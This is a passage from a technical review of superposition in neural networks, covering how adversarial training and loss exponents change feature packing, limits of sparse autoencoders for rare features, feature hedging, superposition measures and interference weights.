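Earlier theory describes a similar build-up of small effects. *Feature Purification* (2020) assumes that inputs are sparse combinations of hidden features. Ordinary training then leaves small, dense mixtures of features in each neuron's weights. These mixtures hardly respond to clean inputs, so they barely reduce accuracy on them, and adversarial training removes the mixtures. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) adds that this depends on sparsity, because the attacker exploits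 the weights of inactive features. Neither argument requires the network to drop features if it has room for all of them, but it lacks that room when n exceeds m.

For an attack to break the tie between packing and dropping features, the network also needs a threshold, or some other reason to read features at full strength. Suppose a linear network is at the minimum squared error, its loss compares the output with the original input, and its readout is the best one for clean data. The worst attack of size ε then adds exactly ε² to the squared error whether the network packs or drops features, so the tie remains. The linear readout reaches this tie by shrinking its estimates, which weakens both the signals and the attack. A threshold readout keeps the signals strong, so it also amplifies the attack.

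### A pentagon under attack

The example of five features in two dimensions shows how this changes the best arrangement. Suppose one feature fires at strength 1, and the pentagon's lengths and biases make it exact on such inputs. The table gives the average squared error under the worst attack, again calculated directly.

| Size of attack | Pentagon | Two opposite pairs, one dropped | Two kept, three dropped |
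|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Of the three arrangements, the pentagon has the lowest error up to an attack size of about 0.2, and the opposite pairs have the lowest above that. From about 0.63, a network that always outputs zero has lower error than all three. Training could make these changes more gradual by adjusting the lengths and biases.

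An attack of size 0.1 is too weak to change the ranking here, but inputs with two active features already count against the pentagon. If the attack affects only the one-feature inputs, the tie point in the earlier rough comparison falls from p = 0.2 to about 0.15, so features must be rarer for the pentagon to be worthwhile.

Raising the exponent counteracts the effect of the attack. With the fourth power of the error, the pentagon keeps the lowest loss on one-feature inputs up to an attack size of about 0.30 instead of 0.20. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a higher exponent preserves some of the superposition that adversarial training removes. Training the same small model with two exponents, each with and without attacks, would test this.

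### Adversarial training in the small ReLU model

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested adversarial attacks on their small ReLU model, limiting each perturbation to 10% of the average input length. Gradient-based attacks were difficult on very sparse data because most outputs were below their thresholds and had zero gradient, so the team calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most harmful one. The model's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

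They also briefly tried adversarial training, using the calculated attack on a random feature. It reduced superposition, but removing it completely took attacks of 80% of the input length. This is consistent with the pentagon example, in which opposite pairs do better than keeping only two features until the attack is very large.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied the effect in more detail in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their ReLU models had 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models with feature firing probabilities from 1 down to 0.1, then trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The attack added a little noise to avoid the missing-gradient problem, then took one gradient step whose length was 10% of the input's.

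The adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary models with the same firing probability. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis compared closely, the mean interference between different features was about twice as high in the model without adversarial training. The geometry of the two kinds of model was otherwise very similar.

Two of their results show that vulnerability depends on more than the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dipped when models arranged features in opposite pairs, and robust models were often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would suggest. The dip makes sense if positive overlaps are especially harmful. An attack can shift the active feature's output by 2.3 times the attack's size for the exact pentagon, compared with 1.4 times for an opposite pair with directions of length one.

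Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training minimises average interference, while adversarial training minimises the largest expected interference on unfamiliar data. They present this as an intuition, not a derivation. Emphasising the maximum can't be the whole explanation, because a high exponent in the loss does that too. The important difference is that in adversarial training the maximum covers the combinations of small activations that an attack creates, which ordinary data rarely contains.

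Their measure of features per dimension depends on the lengths of the feature directions, so it would also fall if a network kept every feature but shortened the directions.

### Which features the network drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counted the dropped features directly. The model again had 100 features in 20 dimensions, and the attack size was 10% of the average input length. A feature counted as dropped if its direction vector was shorter than 0.01. At four sparsity levels (p = 0.22, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10), adversarial training dropped more features than ordinary training.

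This supports the idea that adversarial training removes features instead of only shortening their directions, but the agreement across all four levels is weaker evidence than it seems. Elimadi chose this range because adversarial training consistently dropped more features there. At p ≥ 0.3, models dropped most features under either kind of training, and at p ≤ 0.02, they kept all of them under both. The experiments therefore show the effect only at moderate sparsity.

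Elimadi then multiplied the strengths of 30 features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to find out which ones the network would drop. The strong features represented robust patterns in images, and the weak ones represented fragile patterns that an attack can easily reverse. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The model with ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

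The match is exact, but it is only weak evidence about interference, because squared error does little to favour representing the weak features in any case. A strong feature is 30 times as strong as a weak one, so omitting it adds 900 times as much squared error. All 70 weak features together account for only about 0.3% of the total squared strength, so even a mild additional pressure could cause the network to drop them.

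The attack was also very large compared with these features. By a rough calculation from the published settings, its size was between 0.9 and 1.4, while no weak feature was stronger than 0.2. An attacker could erase or imitate a weak feature even if it had a dimension to itself, and representing it would then add more error than omitting it. Elimadi mentions both this direct effect and interference, but the experiment can't separate them. A better test would use features of equal strength but unequal overlap.

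The evidence from overlaps has a problem too. Elimadi reports that dropped features had higher or less negative interference than those the network kept, whose values were close to −1. But the paper's formula uses WWᵀ, where W is the weight matrix, and this gives a 20 × 20 table comparing hidden units. Comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW, which gives a 100 × 100 table. The text describes comparisons between features, so the error may be only in the formula.

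Even with the right table, the comparison wouldn't establish why the network dropped a feature. Elimadi scaled all directions to equal length and measured their overlaps after training. A direction shorter than 0.01 before scaling causes almost no interference at any angle, so its overlaps after training don't show how much interference the feature caused before the network dropped it. Elimadi also summed the signed overlaps, so positive and negative ones could cancel. A total of −1 could come from one opposite partner or many small negative overlaps.

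### How overlaps shape attacks on classifiers

If attacks work through overlaps between features, we should be able to predict their form from the features' directions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this on classifiers trained only in the ordinary way. They treated each class as a feature and took its direction to be the one the last layer uses to score that class.

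In the synthetic task, the input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most. A linear layer compressed this evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes, and a second linear layer scored the classes. The most efficient attack for changing the prediction from class s to class t changes each input coordinate in proportion to the inner product of its direction with w_t − w_s, the difference between the two classes' directions. Changing the evidence for an unrelated third class can therefore help the attack if that class's direction overlaps with this difference.

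The arrangement of the class directions matters as well as the number of dimensions. For example, three classes can have directions in a plane, with the first two at right angles. If the third direction lies halfway between them, it overlaps equally with both, so an attack from the first class to the second doesn't change the evidence for the third. Turning the third direction by 90 degrees makes it overlap positively with one of the other two and negatively with the other, so the same attack changes that evidence strongly.

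Gradient-based attacks on the trained models had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted attack. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, where success required the correct answer to stay the same. In a two-dimensional layer, accuracy under attack fell from 76% for four classes to 11% for eight.

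Shi and colleagues point out that the formula for the best attack isn't enough by itself to establish superposition as the cause of vulnerability. The formula applies to any linear classifier, including one with perpendicular directions. The evidence that superposition is the cause comes mainly from the controls, which also changed the number of dimensions or classes.

The results for image classifiers are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the last layer of a vision transformer and trained the model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the inserted layer had two dimensions, overlaps between class directions predicted which other classes an attack would affect, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16.

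But accuracy under attack hardly changed, from 11.5% with the narrowest layer to 13.8% with the widest, while accuracy on clean images rose from 58% to 89%. Making the class directions nearly perpendicular therefore did not make the classifier robust. Attackers had other weaknesses to use, which could include overlaps in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues take this result as evidence that vulnerability is not simply a result of low capacity, and conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability in their controlled setting but not necessary.

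### When adversarial training adds features

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so evidence about adversarial training is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions of the network more accurately. They interpret this as less superposition and could not think of another cause, but Shi and colleagues note that Gorton and Lewis did not test for other causes.

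Attacked images also activated more autoencoder features than clean ones. In the last stage, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that attacks make many features fire together, although a one-step attack raised the average only to 128.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) that adversarial training can also increase the effective number of features, which they estimated from how evenly activation was spread across a sparse autoencoder's features. They varied the task, the width of the network and the strength of the attack.

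| Setting | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Two classes | up to twice as many |
| Ten classes | up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer with 8 units | fewer at every task difficulty |
| One hidden layer with 512 units | more, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, late layers | up to four times as many |

Bereska and colleagues conclude that whether adversarial training adds or removes features depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. It adds features when the task is simple or the network is wide, perhaps because extra features help defend against attacks, and removes them when the task is hard or the network is narrow. In ResNet-18, the increase in late layers disappeared when they reduced the network to a quarter of its width.

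The small ReLU models belong to the second group. They must reconstruct 100 given features from 20 dimensions and can't learn better ones, so removing overlap means losing features. A wide classifier only has to choose the right class, so it can replace fragile features with others, and it may have room to do so without adding much overlap. The interference hypothesis therefore predicts fewer features only where dimensions are scarce. It doesn't explain why the number of features should rise as much as fourfold elsewhere.

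Some of the rise may come from the attacked images themselves. Bereska and colleagues combined measurements on clean and attacked inputs to estimate these trends, and the more strongly trained networks faced stronger attacks. If attacks activate more autoencoder features, as they did in Gorton and Lewis's experiment, the effective number could rise without any change in what the network represents. The gap between measurements on clean and attacked inputs varied unpredictably, from negligible to substantial.

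Capacity doesn't explain every result. With three classes, moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it. Some fully connected networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. The two ResNet-18 studies used different images and measures, so their apparent disagreement about late layers could have several causes. More effective features don't necessarily mean more overlap, since each new feature can have its own direction if the layer has spare dimensions.

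## What the loss implies for interpretability methods

Researchers often test an interpretability method on a small network whose workings they already know before applying it to a language model. If the method is meant to separate overlapping features, the small network has to contain some, and training it on squared error doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Test beds without superposition

The network with 50 neurons and 100 features shows how such a test can go wrong. After training on squared error, half of the features have a neuron each, so a method that only listed the neurons would describe the network perfectly, even if it couldn't handle superposition. After training on the fourth power of the error, the features share neurons, and listing the neurons no longer identifies any of the features.

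A builder should therefore first check each feature's error separately. If half of the features have no error and the other half have the error of a network that does nothing, there is no superposition. Similar error across features suggests superposition but doesn't prove it, so the builder should next compare the network's total loss, including false outputs for absent features, with that of the best network they can construct by hand without superposition. If the trained network does much better, they still have to rule out other explanations, such as the residual connection in the first version of this network.

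This network's original purpose was to test parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that each carry out one mechanism. Goodfire, an interpretability company, expects such methods to work on representations in superposition and to avoid feature splitting, where a method breaks one feature into several narrower ones. The fourth-power network would directly test the first expectation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote in July 2026 that they planned to run this test, but their paper does not report any results from it.

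Researchers may disagree about the correct decomposition of a network even when they fully understand it. Many decomposition methods assume that the components' weights sum to the network's weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives a simple case where this fails. A network has to double two features, which it stores in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would sum to 4.

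Methods that only extract features can be tested on directly generated activations, without a trained network. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this on a large scale, with known features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. It revealed that one type of sparse autoencoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting interference, without learning the true features. But the benchmark's feature directions are specified rather than learned, so it can't show which overlaps a given loss would have produced.

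### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder is itself a small network with a loss. From a layer's activations h, it computes a strength for each of a large number of units called latents, and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

s = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Ds + d

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the hope is that it matches one feature. Training usually minimises

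‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths s).

The first term of a sparse autoencoder's loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second keeps most latents at zero strength, so that a few explain each input. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the largest strengths. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly connected to the behaviour of the model under study.

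That connection is weak for rare features. Suppose 50 features fire on each token, all at strength 1 and in nearly perpendicular directions, so the squared length of the activations is about 50. An autoencoder that fails to explain 20% of this has an average squared error of 10. If it also leaves out a feature that fires on one token in 100,000, the error on that token rises by about 1, and the average rises by 0.00001, a millionth of its previous value. The feature might determine whether the model writes malicious code, but the error added on that token depends only on the length of the feature's vector.

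Rarity does harm only because features compete for a limited number of latents. The sparsity penalty for a feature applies only when it fires, so the penalty and the benefit of representing it shrink in proportion as it gets rarer. In this example, a latent for the feature lowers the loss for any λ below 2, however rare the feature is. But if one latent is left and a second missing feature fires on 1% of tokens, using the latent for the common feature lowers the loss a thousand times as much as using it for the rare one. The rare feature would have to be about 32 times as strong to get the latent instead. Raising the loss exponent q would not change the ranking of two equally strong features, because omitting either one adds to the loss its frequency p multiplied by the qth power of its strength.

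Real autoencoders appear to run out of latents. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports that a very large autoencoder had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. The researchers who built it estimated that reliably capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take a billion latents.

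Sparse autoencoders also learn rare features slowly, which is a separate problem. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient for a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature fires. With 16,384 features whose frequency falls as 1/rank, plain gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long to correct its slowest direction as its fastest. With Adam, the usual optimiser, the ratio is still at least 128 in a simplified analysis.

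BeFOND rescales the updates to compensate for rarity and replaces the single-step encoder with repeated steps in which overlapping latents compete to explain the input. In a synthetic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and one latent per feature, it detected the rarest quarter of the features better than every autoencoder in the comparison. BeFOND still uses a form of squared error for reconstruction, so recovering rare features does not require a tail-weighted loss. However, the theorem behind the rescaling assumes that the latents' activations stay fixed while the directions change, and the repeated steps require more compute.

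Evidence about particular rare concepts is thinner. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a failed search for purple underparts in an autoencoder for bird photographs, in which none of the four retrieved images showed them. The paper's explanation is that too few photographs contained the attribute for a latent to form, but this is a single case.

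By contrast, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a very clean latent for a raised half of the diaphragm, which fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. Across the latents in that study, frequency and interpretability did not correlate. This comparison includes only the latents that training produced, so it can't show how many rare findings have no latent. Even this latent fired at about 30 times the rate of the feature in the example above.

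### Feature hedging

Squared error can also distort the features that an autoencoder does represent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the latent learned the more frequent one correctly. When the second feature could fire only together with the first, as "dog" fires only with "animal", the latent combined the first with about a quarter as much of the second. When the two tended to exclude each other, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

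"Feature Hedging: Correlated Features Break Narrow Sparse Autoencoders" traces the mixing of correlated features in a single latent to the reconstruction loss. A latent that ignores the second feature has an error of 1 whenever that feature fires. A mixed latent has smaller errors on more inputs, which gives a lower total squared error. A network makes the same tradeoff between omission and interference when it represents more features than it has dimensions.

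If so, a higher exponent should make hedging worse. In one of their cases, the first feature fires alone on 30% of inputs and both fire on 10%. For this case, the table shows the best direction for a single latent when the loss is the length of the reconstruction error raised to different powers. The figures come from direct calculation, with no sparsity penalty.

| Power of the error | Amount of the second feature, relative to the first | Loss, relative to an unmixed latent |
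|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

Mixing removes 85% of the loss under the fourth power, instead of 30%. The first power removes the incentive to mix here, but not in every case. If the two features fired together more often than the first fired alone, the best latent under the first power would point exactly along their sum. An exponent that helps pack features into a network can therefore be a bad choice for separating them.

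A stronger sparsity penalty prevented hedging between features with a mild positive correlation, but not in the other two cases. Adding latents also helps, and with one latent for each feature, the autoencoder learned the correlated features correctly. An autoencoder trained on a language model, though, almost certainly has fewer latents than the model has features.

To estimate hedging in trained autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents and continued training both with and without them. They then measured how much farther the old latents had moved along the new latents' directions than expected for random directions. In Gemma-2-2b, the effect was largest with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it did not reach zero even with 65,536. In one example, a new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to the HTML attribute used to link them.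 Random directions may be too lenient a baseline, because old and new latents both concentrate where the activations vary most.

Adding latents also worsens feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stops firing on special cases that have their own latents. For example, a latent for American cities might not fire on New York. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty, not the reconstruction error, so changing the exponent alone would not fix it.

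### Giving more weight to badly reconstructed tokens

Muhamed and colleagues did try a tail-weighted loss. They replaced the average of the ordinary loss L over a batch of tokens with

(1/t) × ln(average of e^(tL)).

When t is close to zero, this loss is nearly the ordinary average. As t grows, the badly reconstructed tokens dominate. A token whose loss is 1 higher than the others has e^t times their weight in the gradient, so at t ≈ 11.5, one such token in 100,000 counts as much as all the others together. This loss puts the extra weight on the whole token, whereas a higher exponent on each error puts it on the largest individual errors.

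The first experiment, on a very small language model, used t = 10⁹, which in practice trains only on the worst token of each batch. The largest errors fell, rare tokens had lower and less variable errors, and the average error rose slightly. The latents' directions also overlapped less. A second experiment fine-tuned an existing autoencoder for the model Gemma-2b on physics text. Larger values of t gave latents to more of the rare tokens, and an AI model's descriptions of the latents better predicted when the latents would fire.

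The latents also became broader, which helps to detect rare concepts but gives less precise control over any one of them. "Rare" here refers to token frequency, which is only a proxy for how often a feature fires. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens is also absent from 96% of batches of 4,096 tokens, and no weighting within a batch can make up for that. Muhamed and colleagues also warn of slower convergence and numerical instability at high t.

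Another option is to score an autoencoder by how much its reconstruction changes the model's output probabilities. This score would account for a feature's effects, but it would still be an average. Suppose omitting the rare feature lowers the probability of the correct token from 90% to 0.1%. Cross-entropy rises by 6.8 nats on that token but by only 0.00007 nats on average. Muhamed and colleagues' tail-weighted autoencoders covered more rare tokens, yet the language model's overall performance with the reconstructions inserted was about the same, which suggests that such an average can miss better coverage of rare tokens.

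### Measures of superposition

The choice of measure raises a similar problem, because most of them average something.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Mean squared overlap | a few pairs of features with nearly the same direction |
| Largest overlap | whether one pair overlaps that much or thousands do |
| Average of each feature's largest overlap | whether the overlapping features ever fire together |
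| Spread of per-feature error | false outputs for absent features, if the errors cover only inputs where the feature fires |
| Effective number of features | rare features, and any that the autoencoder did not find |
| Spectral measures | differences between arrangements that cover the space equally evenly |

The third measure, which Vafaii and colleagues use for synthetic data, fixes a weakness of the first two. If each of 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions had one neighbour with an overlap of 0.9, the mean square would barely change, but this average would be 0.9, compared with about 0.14 for random directions. It would take little computation for the output layers of language models. It ignores signs, so opposite directions score as badly as identical ones.

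Bereska and colleagues calculate the effective number of features by taking each latent's share of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and raising e to the entropy of these shares. If 100 latents have equal shares, the result is 100, and it is lower if a few dominate. Dividing by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. In 100 small models with 20 features and 5 neurons, the estimate from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights.

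Rare features add little to the effective number of features. If 50 features are active on each token and the effective number is 5,000, adding a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens raises it by less than 0.01. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at some point, but the effective number was 5,600. The effective number also depends on the autoencoder's settings. With a weak sparsity penalty, it kept growing as Bereska and colleagues added latents, probably because the autoencoder was splitting features. They recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way.

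Spectral measures use the m × m matrix WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions. Its eigenvectors show which features share a subspace, and renumbering the features doesn't change the matrix. For example, Ivanov and colleagues place rock, paper and scissors 120 degrees apart in a plane, and heads and tails in opposite directions along a third axis. The plane has an eigenvalue of 3/2 and the axis an eigenvalue of 2, which separates the two games. But the eigenvalues can't distinguish two tight frames with the same number of unit directions, such as the doubled perpendicular pair and the four lines 45 degrees apart.

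The spread of per-feature error is the only measure in the table that reflects what the network gets right, but it requires a list of the true features, so researchers can use it only in test beds. Elsewhere, they have to combine an average measure with one that is sensitive to the largest overlaps.

### Real connections and by-products of overlap

Overlap also affects the connections between features. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature on another feature or on an output, calculated by multiplying the network's weight matrices along the path between them. If the path runs through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, overlaps create virtual weights between unrelated features. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights and consider them a possible "fundamental bottleneck" for reading a whole network's computations from its weights, though they describe their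 results as preliminary.

In the small ReLU model, with 100 features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.02, each virtual weight was classified by deleting it and measuring the change in the loss. Deleting a real weight raises the loss, while deleting an interference weight lowers it or makes no difference. Training a second model from another random start also helped distinguish them, because the real weights were large in both models while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Size alone nearly separated the two kinds in this model, but their sizes overlapped in a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions.

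After full training at p = 0.001, the model had no neat geometry, but none of its interference weights exceeded a certain size. Olah and colleagues hadn't expected this limit, but it is consistent with the threshold in the model's readout, which leaves training only large interference to reduce.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output favoured "utions" as the next token. In the training data, "utions" never followed "IN", so the weight could only make predictions worse. Because the weight connects tokens to tokens, a faulty autoencoder can't have caused it.

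Cross-entropy helps explain how such a weight survives training. Other paths through the model lower the score of "utions" so much that its probability stays close to zero, so the loss has almost no gradient to shrink the weight. Turner and colleagues therefore ranked weights by effectiveness, an estimate of how much deleting each one changes the output probabilities. The weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Deleting the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, far less than deleting the smallest 70%.

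Ranking the weights by effectiveness did not completely isolate the real ones, because helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the ranking. The model had 331 million virtual weights, and about half of those in a random sample had a helpful effect on average, so even a perfect filter would leave an enormous number to read. Turner and colleagues suggest looking for a better set of units than tokens and autoencoder-style features.

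Both tests also average over the training data. A connection that matters on only one token in 100,000 would look ineffective and might be among the first removed. This filter has the same weakness as the autoencoder's loss for a safety researcher looking for rarely triggered behaviour.

### Training networks that are easier to read

It might be simpler to train networks with less superposition in the first place. Penalizing overlaps between features directly would require a list of the features, which nobody has for a real network, so the available options reduce overlap indirectly.

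The first approach is to make interference increase the loss more, so that the network drops features instead of packing them. Adversarial training does this in some small models. The remaining features are easier to read, but the network can no longer use the others. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, has a similar drawback. In Bereska and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the effective number of features by up to half, and accuracy also fell. They suspect that each feature spreads over several neurons so that it isn't lost when some are switched off, which would make single neurons harder to interpret even though there are fewer features.

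The softmax linear unit (SoLU), introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to reduce superposition in language models by changing the activation function instead of the loss. It multiplies each activation by its softmax share, so strong activations suppress weak ones. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) inserted SoLU into small image classifiers in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in two MobileNet designs and by about 1% in ConvNeXt.

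Hollard and colleagues infer that the MobileNet designs depend on interference and ConvNeXt does not, but the drop could have other causes, since SoLU changes how the whole network trains. In one of the two MobileNet designs, the internal feature maps became more alike after the change, though the method was meant to make them less alike. Hollard and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the new networks more easily.

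A newer approach forces most of a network's weights to be zero during training. According to Turner and colleagues, this produces smaller circuits that people can follow but makes the network somewhat less capable, and the trade-off improves in larger networks. A replication found that these circuits can misrepresent how the network computes its answers.

Removing all overlap may not be desirable. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions only to save space from those that share them because they are related. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, their overlaps encode the order of the days, and a loss that forced the seven directions apart would destroy this information, which an interpreter wants to see.

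A loss could instead make superposition more regular. The fourth-power network has far more superposition than the squared-error network, yet three numbers and a list of codewords reproduce most of its performance. Anyone who knows the code can tell which feature is active from the pattern of neurons. For this to help interpret real networks, they would have to learn similarly regular codes for much more varied computations. The evidence for codewords so far comes from single-layer networks with simple tasks.
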